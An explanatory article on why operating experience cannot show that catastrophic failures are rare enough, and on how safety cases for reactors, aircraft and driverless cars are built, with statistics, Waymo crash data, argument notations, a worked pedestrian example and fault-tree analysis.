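# Safety cases and minimal-risk fallbacks where catastrophic failures are too rare to measure

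## Why operating experience cannot show that catastrophic failures are rare enough

Nuclear reactors, passenger aircraft, railway signalling and driverless cars can all fail in ways that kill people, and their designers aim to make such failures extremely rare. Running a system and counting its failures cannot show how often the gravest ones occur, because a system good enough to put into service would probably get through any affordable test without one. Engineers and regulators therefore rely on safety cases and fallbacks instead. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer perform its task safely, and it is meant to bring the system to a safe state, in which it can remain without causing serious harm. Dropping control rods into a reactor core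 is a fallback, and the shut-down reactor is in a safe state. An airliner at cruising height cannot easily reach a safe state, because it has to keep flying until it can land. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to adopt both ideas.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the loss of coolant in a reactor. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A failure rate is the average number of failures per hour (or per mile) and suits equipment that works continuously, such as flight controls. Protective equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong needs a different measure, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it has to act. The acceptance criterion is the level of risk, often a number, below which a regulator or operator judges the system acceptable, and this section's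 argument depends on how small that number is.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour and that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of seeing no failure at all in T hours is then e^(−λT). A long quiet run makes high values of λ hard to believe, and the usual convention is to reject every value under which so quiet a run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline value satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives

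λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

After T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/T. Claiming a rate below λ with that confidence therefore requires about 3/λ hours of failure-free operation, or about 4.6/λ hours for 99 per cent confidence. For a protective system, the calculation uses demands instead of hours. If the probability of failure on each demand is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, so claiming a probability below p with 95 per cent confidence requires about 3/p failure-free demands. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both cases for the reliability levels of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems.

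The best-known target comes from aviation. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives one failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) as the sort of figure that applies to civil flight-control systems, whose failure can be catastrophic. To support that figure from operating experience alone, an operator would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 342,000 years to log those hours, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century.

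For automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation in a footnote, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The figure is not binding. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can demonstrate that its vehicles bring no unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as an overall risk higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would log 48,000 hours daily and reach that total in about 1.7 years.

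European law has so far kept fleets smaller than that. Driverless vehicles have entered the EU market through a small-series scheme, which is limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, according to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). If registrations were spread evenly over time and every car drove 12 hours a day, one type would need about three years to reach 30 million hours. The 2026 regulation begins to lift the limit, starting with automated valet parking, but does not change the 10⁻⁷ footnote.

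A vehicle type that meets the criterion would often fail such a test. If its true rate were exactly 10⁻⁷, it would have a 5 per cent chance of completing the 30 million hours without a death. At half that rate, the chance would be 22 per cent. Even a type with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail about one time in four.

A single failure increases the operating time needed to show that a system meets its target, but it does not prove that the system misses it. With one failure in T hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate λ solves e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives 4.74/T.

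| Criterion | Exposure with no failure | Exposure with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,700 demands |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 47 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

The 4,000 cars would then need 2.7 years instead of 1.7. Strictly, a tester has to choose between the two columns before the test starts. A tester who first tries to finish without a failure, and extends the test only if one occurs, gives a bad system two chances to pass, which lowers the real confidence below 95 per cent.

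### What a count of hours takes for granted

These calculations hold only if the failure rate stays constant, every failure is noticed, and future use resembles past use. Ladkin and Littlewood say an assessor must first establish and document such assumptions, and they describe how often people skip this step. In their typical case, a client wants to run a critical function on an existing operating system and brings logs of some 10⁸ hours without a failure of that function. The logs are long enough for the tables, but the tables apply only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the logged ones. For an operating system, a single "input" is the whole timed sequence of events between start-up and shut-down, and such a sequence hardly ever repeats.

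Two of their examples show what operating experience can miss. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its critical job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. Logs from normal service contain no trace of the mode, so a new customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination will see failures that never appeared in the record. In the other example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

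Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs must be identical, not just similar. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every inference from experience, and engineers routinely reason from similar conditions. But the strict requirement has some merit at very low failure rates, because one rare situation can account for all the risk. If a car meets a certain road layout once in a million hours and the encounter always ends in a death, that layout adds 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, ten times the EU's indicative figure. A fleet that drove 100,000 hours in a city with this layout would still have about a 90% chance of never meeting it.

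Software changes also reduce how much operating experience can be counted. Littlewood argues that the conservative course after a repair is to treat the program as new and count only the failure-free time since then. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. If a release stayed in use for eight weeks at that pace, it would gather 32 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance would support only an upper limit of about 9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, several times the rate of ordinary American drivers.

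Giving the older miles no weight after each new release is probably too harsh, because most of the code and most of the streets stay the same. How much weight they deserve depends on what changed and how the change could go wrong. Engineers have to judge this, since it can't be determined from the failure count.

### Why debugging does not escape the limit

Software improves during testing as programmers remove the faults that testers find. If the improvement follows a regular curve, statisticians can use a reliability-growth model to extend the curve and predict a failure rate far lower than anyone could measure. Butler and Finelli examined this method at NASA's Langley Research Center in 1993 and concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that it helps but falls far short of showing that catastrophic failures are rare enough.

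In plain life testing, a tester runs copies of the finished system and waits for failures. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant flight computers cost so much that a test rarely includes more than ten.

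They next apply a growth model to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program's chance of failure on a given input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.00077 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, with each repair dividing the failure rate by about four. If the program controlled an aircraft, took in ten inputs a second and were allowed a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, its chance of failure per input could be no higher than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the line continued that far, the program would reach this level after its 23rd repair.

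Nobody can repair the 23rd bug before finding it, and by that stage it would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, or about once in 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs, finding the last bug that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The calculation also favors the model by assuming that a line fitted to half a dozen points holds over a further eleven powers of ten.

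Littlewood's own data support this. In one command and control system, the total time on test rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 seconds to 1,054. He attributes the diminishing return to differences in how often faults cause failures. The faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed early, leaving faults that are each very unlikely to appear. In records from large IBM systems, about a third of all faults each appeared roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Such a fault hardly matters for one machine, but 5,000 machines with the same software would encounter it about once a year in total, and a program may contain many such faults.

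Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same limit by another route, also in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Their argument is Bayesian: it treats the failure rate as an unknown quantity about which an assessor holds beliefs, and it revises those beliefs as evidence comes in. Take an assessor who begins with no view of the rate, so that every value counts as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, the chance that the system survives a further s hours is

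t / (t + s)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give even odds that the next thousand hours will also be failure-free, and about one chance in a million that the next billion will be. An assessor who wants to claim much more than this has to get the extra confidence from something other than the test.

Some safety targets can still be tested, depending on how many trials they require and how quickly a tester can run them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day in service, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, their 10⁻⁹ target would take 1.3 years to check. Flight controls process inputs ten or more times a second, so testing them takes at least as long as operating them. Reactor protection is easier to test because it seldom has to act and testers can simulate the occasions on which it would. The software-based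 primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had a required probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. By Ladkin and Littlewood's table, 4,600 representative demands without a failure support that figure with 99 per cent confidence. Engineers carried out extensive statistical testing of the Sizewell software, but only after the regulator had licensed it. A target of 10⁻³ is enough only where there is other protection independent of the software.

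### What driverless mileage can now resolve

Road traffic lies between these cases. Human drivers have minor collisions often, injure people less often and kill them rarely, so a fleet can be large enough to measure its rate of minor collisions but far too small to measure its rate of deaths.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads then saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/λ rule with miles in place of hours. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because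 that precision requires nearly a hundred deaths. The arithmetic still holds, but a fleet of 100 cars is no longer a realistic benchmark.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Three months earlier the total was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). The company is now within 2 per cent of 275 million miles, the smallest distance that Kalra and Paddock gave for testing the fatality rate, but the fatality question is still far from settled. A system that stayed the same throughout would have to drive those 275 million miles without a death, and the comparison is with a national average that includes motorways and country roads. A single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo states that it does not yet have the mileage for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes in the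 areas where it drives, and it publishes no separate fatality rate. It is even further from showing that it meets the EU's indicative figure, which would take 30 million hours even with a spotless record. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo has driven fewer than 14 million hours, less than half of that.

Operating experience can show how often less severe outcomes occur. Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison counts every crash, regardless of fault. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and mileage.

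| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 180 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |

The fleet had 180 injury crashes, against roughly 1,000 that human drivers would have had over the same distance, and chance cannot explain the difference. Three of its crashes caused serious injury, where the benchmark predicts about 58. An exact 95 per cent interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is very likely 85 per cent or more if the benchmark is sound. Three crashes are enough to establish this because the difference is so large. A fleet only 10 or 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need a far longer record to show an improvement.

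Waymo chose the human benchmark, which is open to argument. It covers only surface streets. Its rate for serious injuries is not corrected for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which if anything makes Waymo look worse by comparison. But the human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a lower rate than theirs does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also pools crashes from all its software releases, explaining that smaller portions of data would have less statistical power. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it does not show how safe the newest release is.

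An independent study supports the general picture, though its data are older and thinner. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. The main obstacle to comparing automated cars with human drivers is that operators of automated cars have to report trivial bumps that a human driver would never mention. To deal with this, the researchers read the narrative of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent of the crashes passed or might have passed that test. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crash involvements per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 per million miles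 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate covers roughly 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, which works out to about 64 crashes.

Such a small number is hard to break down reliably by city. Carrier Management (2026) reports 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The Austin figure is weak evidence in either direction, but it shows that a clear overall result can become unclear for a single city, and a company about to open in a new city needs to know about that city. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers, and crashes on slower streets are milder.

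The IIHS analysis found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. This is close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent, which covers a later and longer period. The agreement between two methods makes the injury result fairly solid for Waymo on the streets studied. The result does not extend to other companies, which need not disclose their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading crash narratives one by one will become impractical as fleets grow.

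Waymo's record now has enough data to detect a difference in the rates of police-reportable crashes, injuries, airbag deployments and, because the gap is so wide, serious injuries. It does not have enough for deaths, or for anything rarer than an ordinary fatal crash, such as a fault that makes many cars fail on the same day.

### Fleet size and the moment of decision

How long it takes to gather enough operating experience depends on the size of the fleet. Ten times as many vehicles reach the same number of hours in a tenth of the time. A large robotaxi service may well be able to measure its fatality rate within some years, but no airline fleet will fly enough hours to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour within the working life of an aircraft design.

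Large fleets, however, exist only after someone has decided to allow them. A developer with 50 test cars that each drive 12 hours a day accumulates 219,000 hours in a year. If nobody dies, the upper limit on the fatality rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 140 times the EU's indicative figure. To collect the rest of the 30 million hours needed, the developer would have to deploy a large fleet before showing that it is safe enough. If the true rate were ten times the EU figure, about 30 people would die during those 30 million hours.

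Before deployment, Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough based on its safety case, not its crash statistics. It uses those statistics as a check after deployment.

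## How a safety case is built

Before deployment, Waymo relies on a safety case, a form of argument that became compulsory for British oil platforms after a disaster in the North Sea.

### From rules to arguments

On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a platform operated by the oil company Occidental, started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British Parliament, contains the Energy Secretary's account of what Cullen found. Inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies. After an earlier accident, a court had fined Occidental because its permit-to-work system, which controls who may do hazardous jobs and when, had broken down. But the inspectors had paid too little attention to how the company managed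 safety, and its senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well.

Until then the government had applied one rigid set of regulations to every platform and enforced it by inspection, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described. Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case covering its safety management, its control of major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew and the means of escape. New regulations would mostly set goals, though some detailed rules would remain. Operators of hazardous chemical sites in Britain had already been writing similar reports under 1984 regulations. The offshore requirement became law in 1992, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate a platform in British waters without a safety case that the regulator had accepted.

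An early review, the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), reported evidence that risk had fallen substantially. The evidence came from risk calculations in a limited number of the operators' own safety cases, so it is weaker than a fall in accidents would have been. Managers at the 21 companies surveyed generally supported the new system, but some doubted the calculated figures for loss of life.

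A safety case suits new technology because writing detailed rules requires knowing the hazards in advance. No regulator in 1990, or for long afterwards, could have written a rule for every situation a driverless car might meet. The drawback is that much depends on how well the operator argues and whether anyone competent checks the argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car can stop within 25 metres from 30 mph". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as a test result, an analysis or an inspection report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The writers start with a top-level claim. It is too broad to support directly, so they divide it into subclaims, and divide those again, until a piece of evidence can support each one.

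Most of these arguments are inductive, meaning their premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) calls such an argument valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. (Logicians use "valid" more strictly, for arguments whose conclusion must follow from the premises.) A safety case can therefore become unsound even if nobody edits it. For example, if a city dims its street lights, a premise about how well the car sees at night may no longer be true.

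The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the underlying pattern in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Suppose a car stopped within 20 metres in all of 50 tests, and an engineer concludes that it can stop within 25 metres on the street. The test results are the data, and the engineer's conclusion is the claim. The engineer also needs a warrant, a reason for moving from the data to the claim, such as that the test track grips the tyres no better than the streets do. A survey of road surfaces could provide backing for the warrant. "On dry roads" would be a qualifier, and "unless the tyres are worn" would be a rebuttal.

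Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) adapts this pattern to engineering. Adelard, a London consultancy, set it out in a 1998 manual. In a CAE diagram, an argument node between each claim and its support contains the warrant.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York, uses the term "goal" for a claim and "solution" for an item of evidence. A strategy, placed between a goal and its subgoals, describes how the writers divided the goal, for example "argue over each identified hazard". GSN also has separate symbols for contexts, assumptions and justifications.

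A context states which system and conditions a claim covers. For a driverless car, it would include the software release and the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for. An assumption is a statement that the writers accept without supporting it in that part of the case, such as "maintenance staff clean the sensors every night". If it proves false, every claim that depends on it loses support. A justification explains a choice, such as comparing the car with attentive drivers instead of average ones. If a justification is weak, the evidence may all be good but support the wrong claim.

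Neither notation helps much in deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that engineers sometimes draw the diagram afterwards, to document decisions they have already made. An argument written that way tends to fit whatever evidence is already available. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, want developers to begin the argument with the first design concept and revise it at every stage. They adopt Kelly's sequence of a preliminary case once the requirements exist, an interim case after the initial design and early validation, and an operational case before the system enters service. If developers find at the concept stage that no available test could support a claim about pedestrians in fog, they can still add a sensor or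 remove fog from the ODD.

### Choosing the top-level claim

The top-level claim determines what evidence the writers have to collect. Four kinds are common.

| Top-level claim | Evidence needed | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is below a stated number | A rate for every significant hazard, and a model that combines the rates | Hazards missing from the model |
| The risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Further safety measures considered, with the cost and benefit of each | A risk that remains high because reducing it costs too much |
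| The vehicle is safer than a human driver | Comparable crash rates for the vehicle and for human drivers | Harm that moves from one group of people to another |
| The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | Several acceptance criteria, a reason for each, and a reason to think the set sufficient | Disagreement over what is reasonable |

The EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would support a numerical claim. Before deployment, the system's estimated death rate has to come from a model, usually a fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures and road situations combine to cause an accident. The accuracy of the result depends on the rates entered for those failures and situations.

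"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British safety law and requires an operator to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an extra thermal camera costs £500 and prevents 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and a robotaxi drives 22,000 hours in its life. Each camera then prevents 0.0011 deaths, at a cost of about £450,000 per death avoided. British transport appraisals value preventing a death at more than £2 million, so the operator would have to fit the camera. If the camera cost £50,000, the operator could probably refuse. The operator would need comparisons like this one as evidence even if the car were already far safer than human drivers. Wagner and Carlan note that Zenzic, a British organisation for connected and automated transport, built its framework for test vehicles on ALARP.

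A claim that the vehicle is safer than a human driver requires a benchmark from the same kinds of streets, which is difficult to establish, as Waymo's comparisons have shown. The claim also allows one group's gain to offset another's loss. Pedestrians make up roughly 18 per cent of American road deaths. If driverless cars cut all other deaths by 80 per cent but doubled pedestrian deaths, 100 deaths would become about 52, and the claim would still be true. Koopman (2024) also hypothesizes that an excellent average would not satisfy people, because they will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves.

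The car industry usually defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, describes unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to society's moral concepts. Under this definition, a developer can consider both average risk and individual crashes, but has to say what counts as reasonable and defend the answer. The EU regulation's definition uses a comparison with manually driven vehicles, so it is close to the claim that the system drives more safely than a human.

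### Published frameworks for driverless cars

Waymo chose absence of unreasonable risk as the standard for its safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company constructs the case for its driverless cars, but does not publish the case itself. The paper sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the platform, such as a blind spot caused by the placement of its sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as getting too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

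For behavioural hazards they classify each acceptance criterion by five attributes:

- how severe the possible harm is
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to someone else's mistake
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the driving, is working normally or in a degraded state
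- whether the criterion applies to single events or to averages

The classification helps find gaps. In Waymo's collision avoidance tests, the ADS has to do at least as well as a computer model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts when the ADS is working normally. They provide no evidence about conflicts that the car starts or driving with a failed sensor, so Waymo needs other methods for those.

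Each criterion then needs one subclaim that it is reasonable and another that credible evidence shows the car meets it. GSN might record the first as a justification, but here it is a claim that somebody has to support. Waymo writes all this in tables instead of diagrams, with columns for limitations and counter-arguments. Favarò and colleagues added those columns because a case that only supports its claims encourages confirmation bias.

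Even with the tables, Waymo has to assume that it can identify a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards, find a measurable indicator for each type, and tell when its set of criteria is complete. Its safety-case team is separate from the people who developed the test methods, and another independent reviewer looks for bias, but that reviewer also works at Waymo. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that a well-made argument does not imply a good ADS. Outsiders can assess the published reasoning but not the evidence Waymo uses to support it.

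Wagner and Carlan's framework is meant for any developer. Its top-level claim is that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD, and the argument has three branches. "Live It Right" covers the organisation, including safety culture and management. "Engineer It Right" covers the design, with fault trees that give each cause of an accident a share of the permitted risk. "Operate It Right" covers restrictions on use, such as routes that avoid school zones, and checks on whether the causes occur as often as the fault trees predict.

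They call the underlying idea a positive trust balance. Without enough crash data before deployment, a developer has to argue from testing, sound engineering, a good safety culture and a commitment to act on what it learns in service. This is a sensible response to missing data, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the company's own conduct. A reader has to trust the people who listed the hazards and ran the tests, much as the Department of Energy had trusted Occidental's managers. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, claims in its published safety case that the vehicle is fail-safe and, similarly, that the enterprise is trustworthy.

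Waymo (2025) sets out twelve criteria for deciding whether a release is ready, but acknowledges that companies still do not agree on how to build a safety case. Common templates make it easier to compare developers' cases. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, describes how to assess cases from several developers by tracing their arguments to ones that others have already reviewed, including the open framework. But if the template omits a hazard, an assessor who relies on it may miss that hazard in every case.

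### What Assurance 2.0 adds

A GSN strategy such as "argue over each identified hazard" can leave the reader to guess why dealing with those hazards is enough. Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from CAE, makes the writers state the reason. Chen and colleagues, who work at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, set out its five permitted kinds of argument step:

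- Concretion replaces an abstract claim with a more specific one.
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts.
- Calculation derives a claim from quantities.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or analysis.

A step may also need a side claim, a statement that justifies the inference. For a decomposition by hazard, the side claim would be "these are all the significant hazards". The step can then be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if each part is true and the parts cover the whole. The side claim may still be wrong, but it is stated explicitly, so a critic can challenge it. Assurance 2.0 also includes defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong. The writers of the safety case must answer each defeater or accept it as remaining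 risk.

Evidence incorporation usually stays inductive, because a test covers only some of the situations a system will meet. Here Assurance 2.0 draws on confirmation theory, the study of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. One simple measure compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

If a safe car passes a test 99 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes 90 per cent of the time, the ratio of the two pass rates is 1.1 and a pass is very weak evidence of safety. If the unsafe car would pass only 1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 99 and a pass is much stronger evidence. An easy test adds almost no evidence, however often the developer repeats it on cars that would pass anyway. The goal of a safety case is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible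 new information would overturn the safety judgement. Deciding whether a case has reached that state also takes judgement.

Chen and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 lacked a standard way to look for missing claims. They divide a self-driving project into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment) and each phase into development steps. At every step they ask about people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment, six headings borrowed from factory quality control. The headings will probably catch some omissions, such as an uncalibrated measuring instrument or an untrained operator, but they can't show that the entries under each heading are complete.

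### A worked example: pedestrians at night

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night. The context limits the claim to one software release, on city streets with speed limits up to 40 mph, when there is no snow or fog. The figures in this example are invented.

The writers first replace "unreasonable" with a measurable limit. They propose that the vehicle should injure pedestrians no more than once in 10 million night miles, which they take to be half the rate of human drivers on the same streets. This limit is a matter of judgement, since "reasonable" does not logically imply "half". A critic might want a separate limit for children, or might reject any car that hits a person whom an attentive driver would have avoided. The writers record their reasons for the limit as a justification.

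They then list the hazards and give each a share of the limit. Detecting a pedestrian too late gets 40 per cent, misjudging where the pedestrian is going gets 20, and choosing a bad speed or path gets another 20. Brake or steering failure gets 10 per cent, and so do service errors such as sending out a car with dirty sensors. The addition is deductive, because if these are the only ways the vehicle can injure a pedestrian and each stays within its share, the total cannot exceed the limit. The hazards need not be independent, since counting an accident with two causes twice makes the total too high. The side claim that the list is complete rests on judgement, which accident records and a hazard analysis report can support but not prove.

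Late detection may therefore cause 4 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per mile. Suppose that a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, so that it has to brake, once in every 1,000 night miles, and that every late detection injures someone. If p is the chance of detecting the pedestrian too late in such an encounter, then

10⁻³ × p ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁸, so p ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁵

This calculation is also deductive, given the two assumptions. Driving logs can provide evidence of how often the encounters occur. Treating every late detection as an injury is deliberately pessimistic.

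"Too late" also needs a distance. At 40 mph a car travels 17.9 metres per second. If the system takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, the stopping distance is

17.9 × 0.5 + 17.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 49 metres

The writers can therefore replace "detects the pedestrian in time" with "detects the pedestrian at least 50 metres away". The substitution follows deductively from the reaction time and the braking rate, which the company supports with software timing logs and a brake-test report. The 50-metre claim does not cover someone who steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, so the case has to address that situation in the part on choice of speed.

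The company's evidence for detection itself is a track-test report. In 400 night runs with adult and child dummies in dark clothing, the system detected every dummy from at least 50 metres away. If the instruments were accurate, the system's success on the track follows deductively. Inferring that it would do as well with people on city streets takes judgement. Even if the dummies were perfect stand-ins, 400 successes would give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.75 per cent on the chance of late detection, nearly 190 times the permitted 4 × 10⁻⁵.

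To reach the permitted figure, the company would need 75,000 encounters without a late detection, or about 75 million night miles. It can generate that many encounters in simulation and cite the simulation report, but it needs a side claim that the simulated darkness, pedestrians and sensor noise match real ones in every respect that affects detection. Accepting that claim is probably the largest judgement in this branch of the case. The engineers could simulate the 400 track runs and compare the detection distances with the measured ones, but a close match would show only that the simulator is accurate for dummies on a test track.

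## What engineering evidence can replace missing failure data

In the pedestrian example, the company used simulation in place of 75 million night miles that it could not drive before deployment. Developers also fill such gaps with fault trees, strict development standards, mathematical proof, scenario tests and calculations from near misses. Each of these methods gives a reason to believe that the rate of catastrophic failure is low, without measuring it, and each reason depends on an assumption that an assessor can examine.

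### Hazard analysis and fault trees

Engineers start by listing what could go wrong. One common technique is the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guide words such as "none", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each function of a design. For braking, the team would ask what happens if the car does not brake, brakes too hard or brakes too late.

A fault tree works backwards from one hazard to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and their probabilities roughly add. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

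Suppose a car has two braking channels, either of which can stop it, and each fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour. A laboratory can check that rate, because 100 test rigs would log the necessary 300,000 failure-free hours in about four months. If the channels fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which no laboratory could measure.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated brake fluid. The two contributions are

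independent failures: (0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁰

shared cause: 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The total is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third channel exposed to the same cause would leave the total at 10⁻⁷. To reach 10⁻⁹ with these channels, the designers would have to cut the shared fraction from one failure in 100 to one in 10,000.

Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives generic values of about 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. With a beta factor of 1 to 10 per cent, the chance of losing both channels is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. The right value for a particular design is hard to find. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic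 uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers usually know a component's total failure rate well but the common-cause share poorly, partly because they often collect failure data one component at a time.

Analysts can still look for ways channels might fail together. A common-cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause affect several components, as *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) explains for nuclear control systems. Two channels might share a supplier, a power source or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. If they run the same program on the same inputs, a software fault will usually disable both at once. Even programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs.

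*The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool in which analysts can enter a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine that hits several components. The tool treats all other faults as independent, so the analysis leaves out any common cause that the analysts don't think of.

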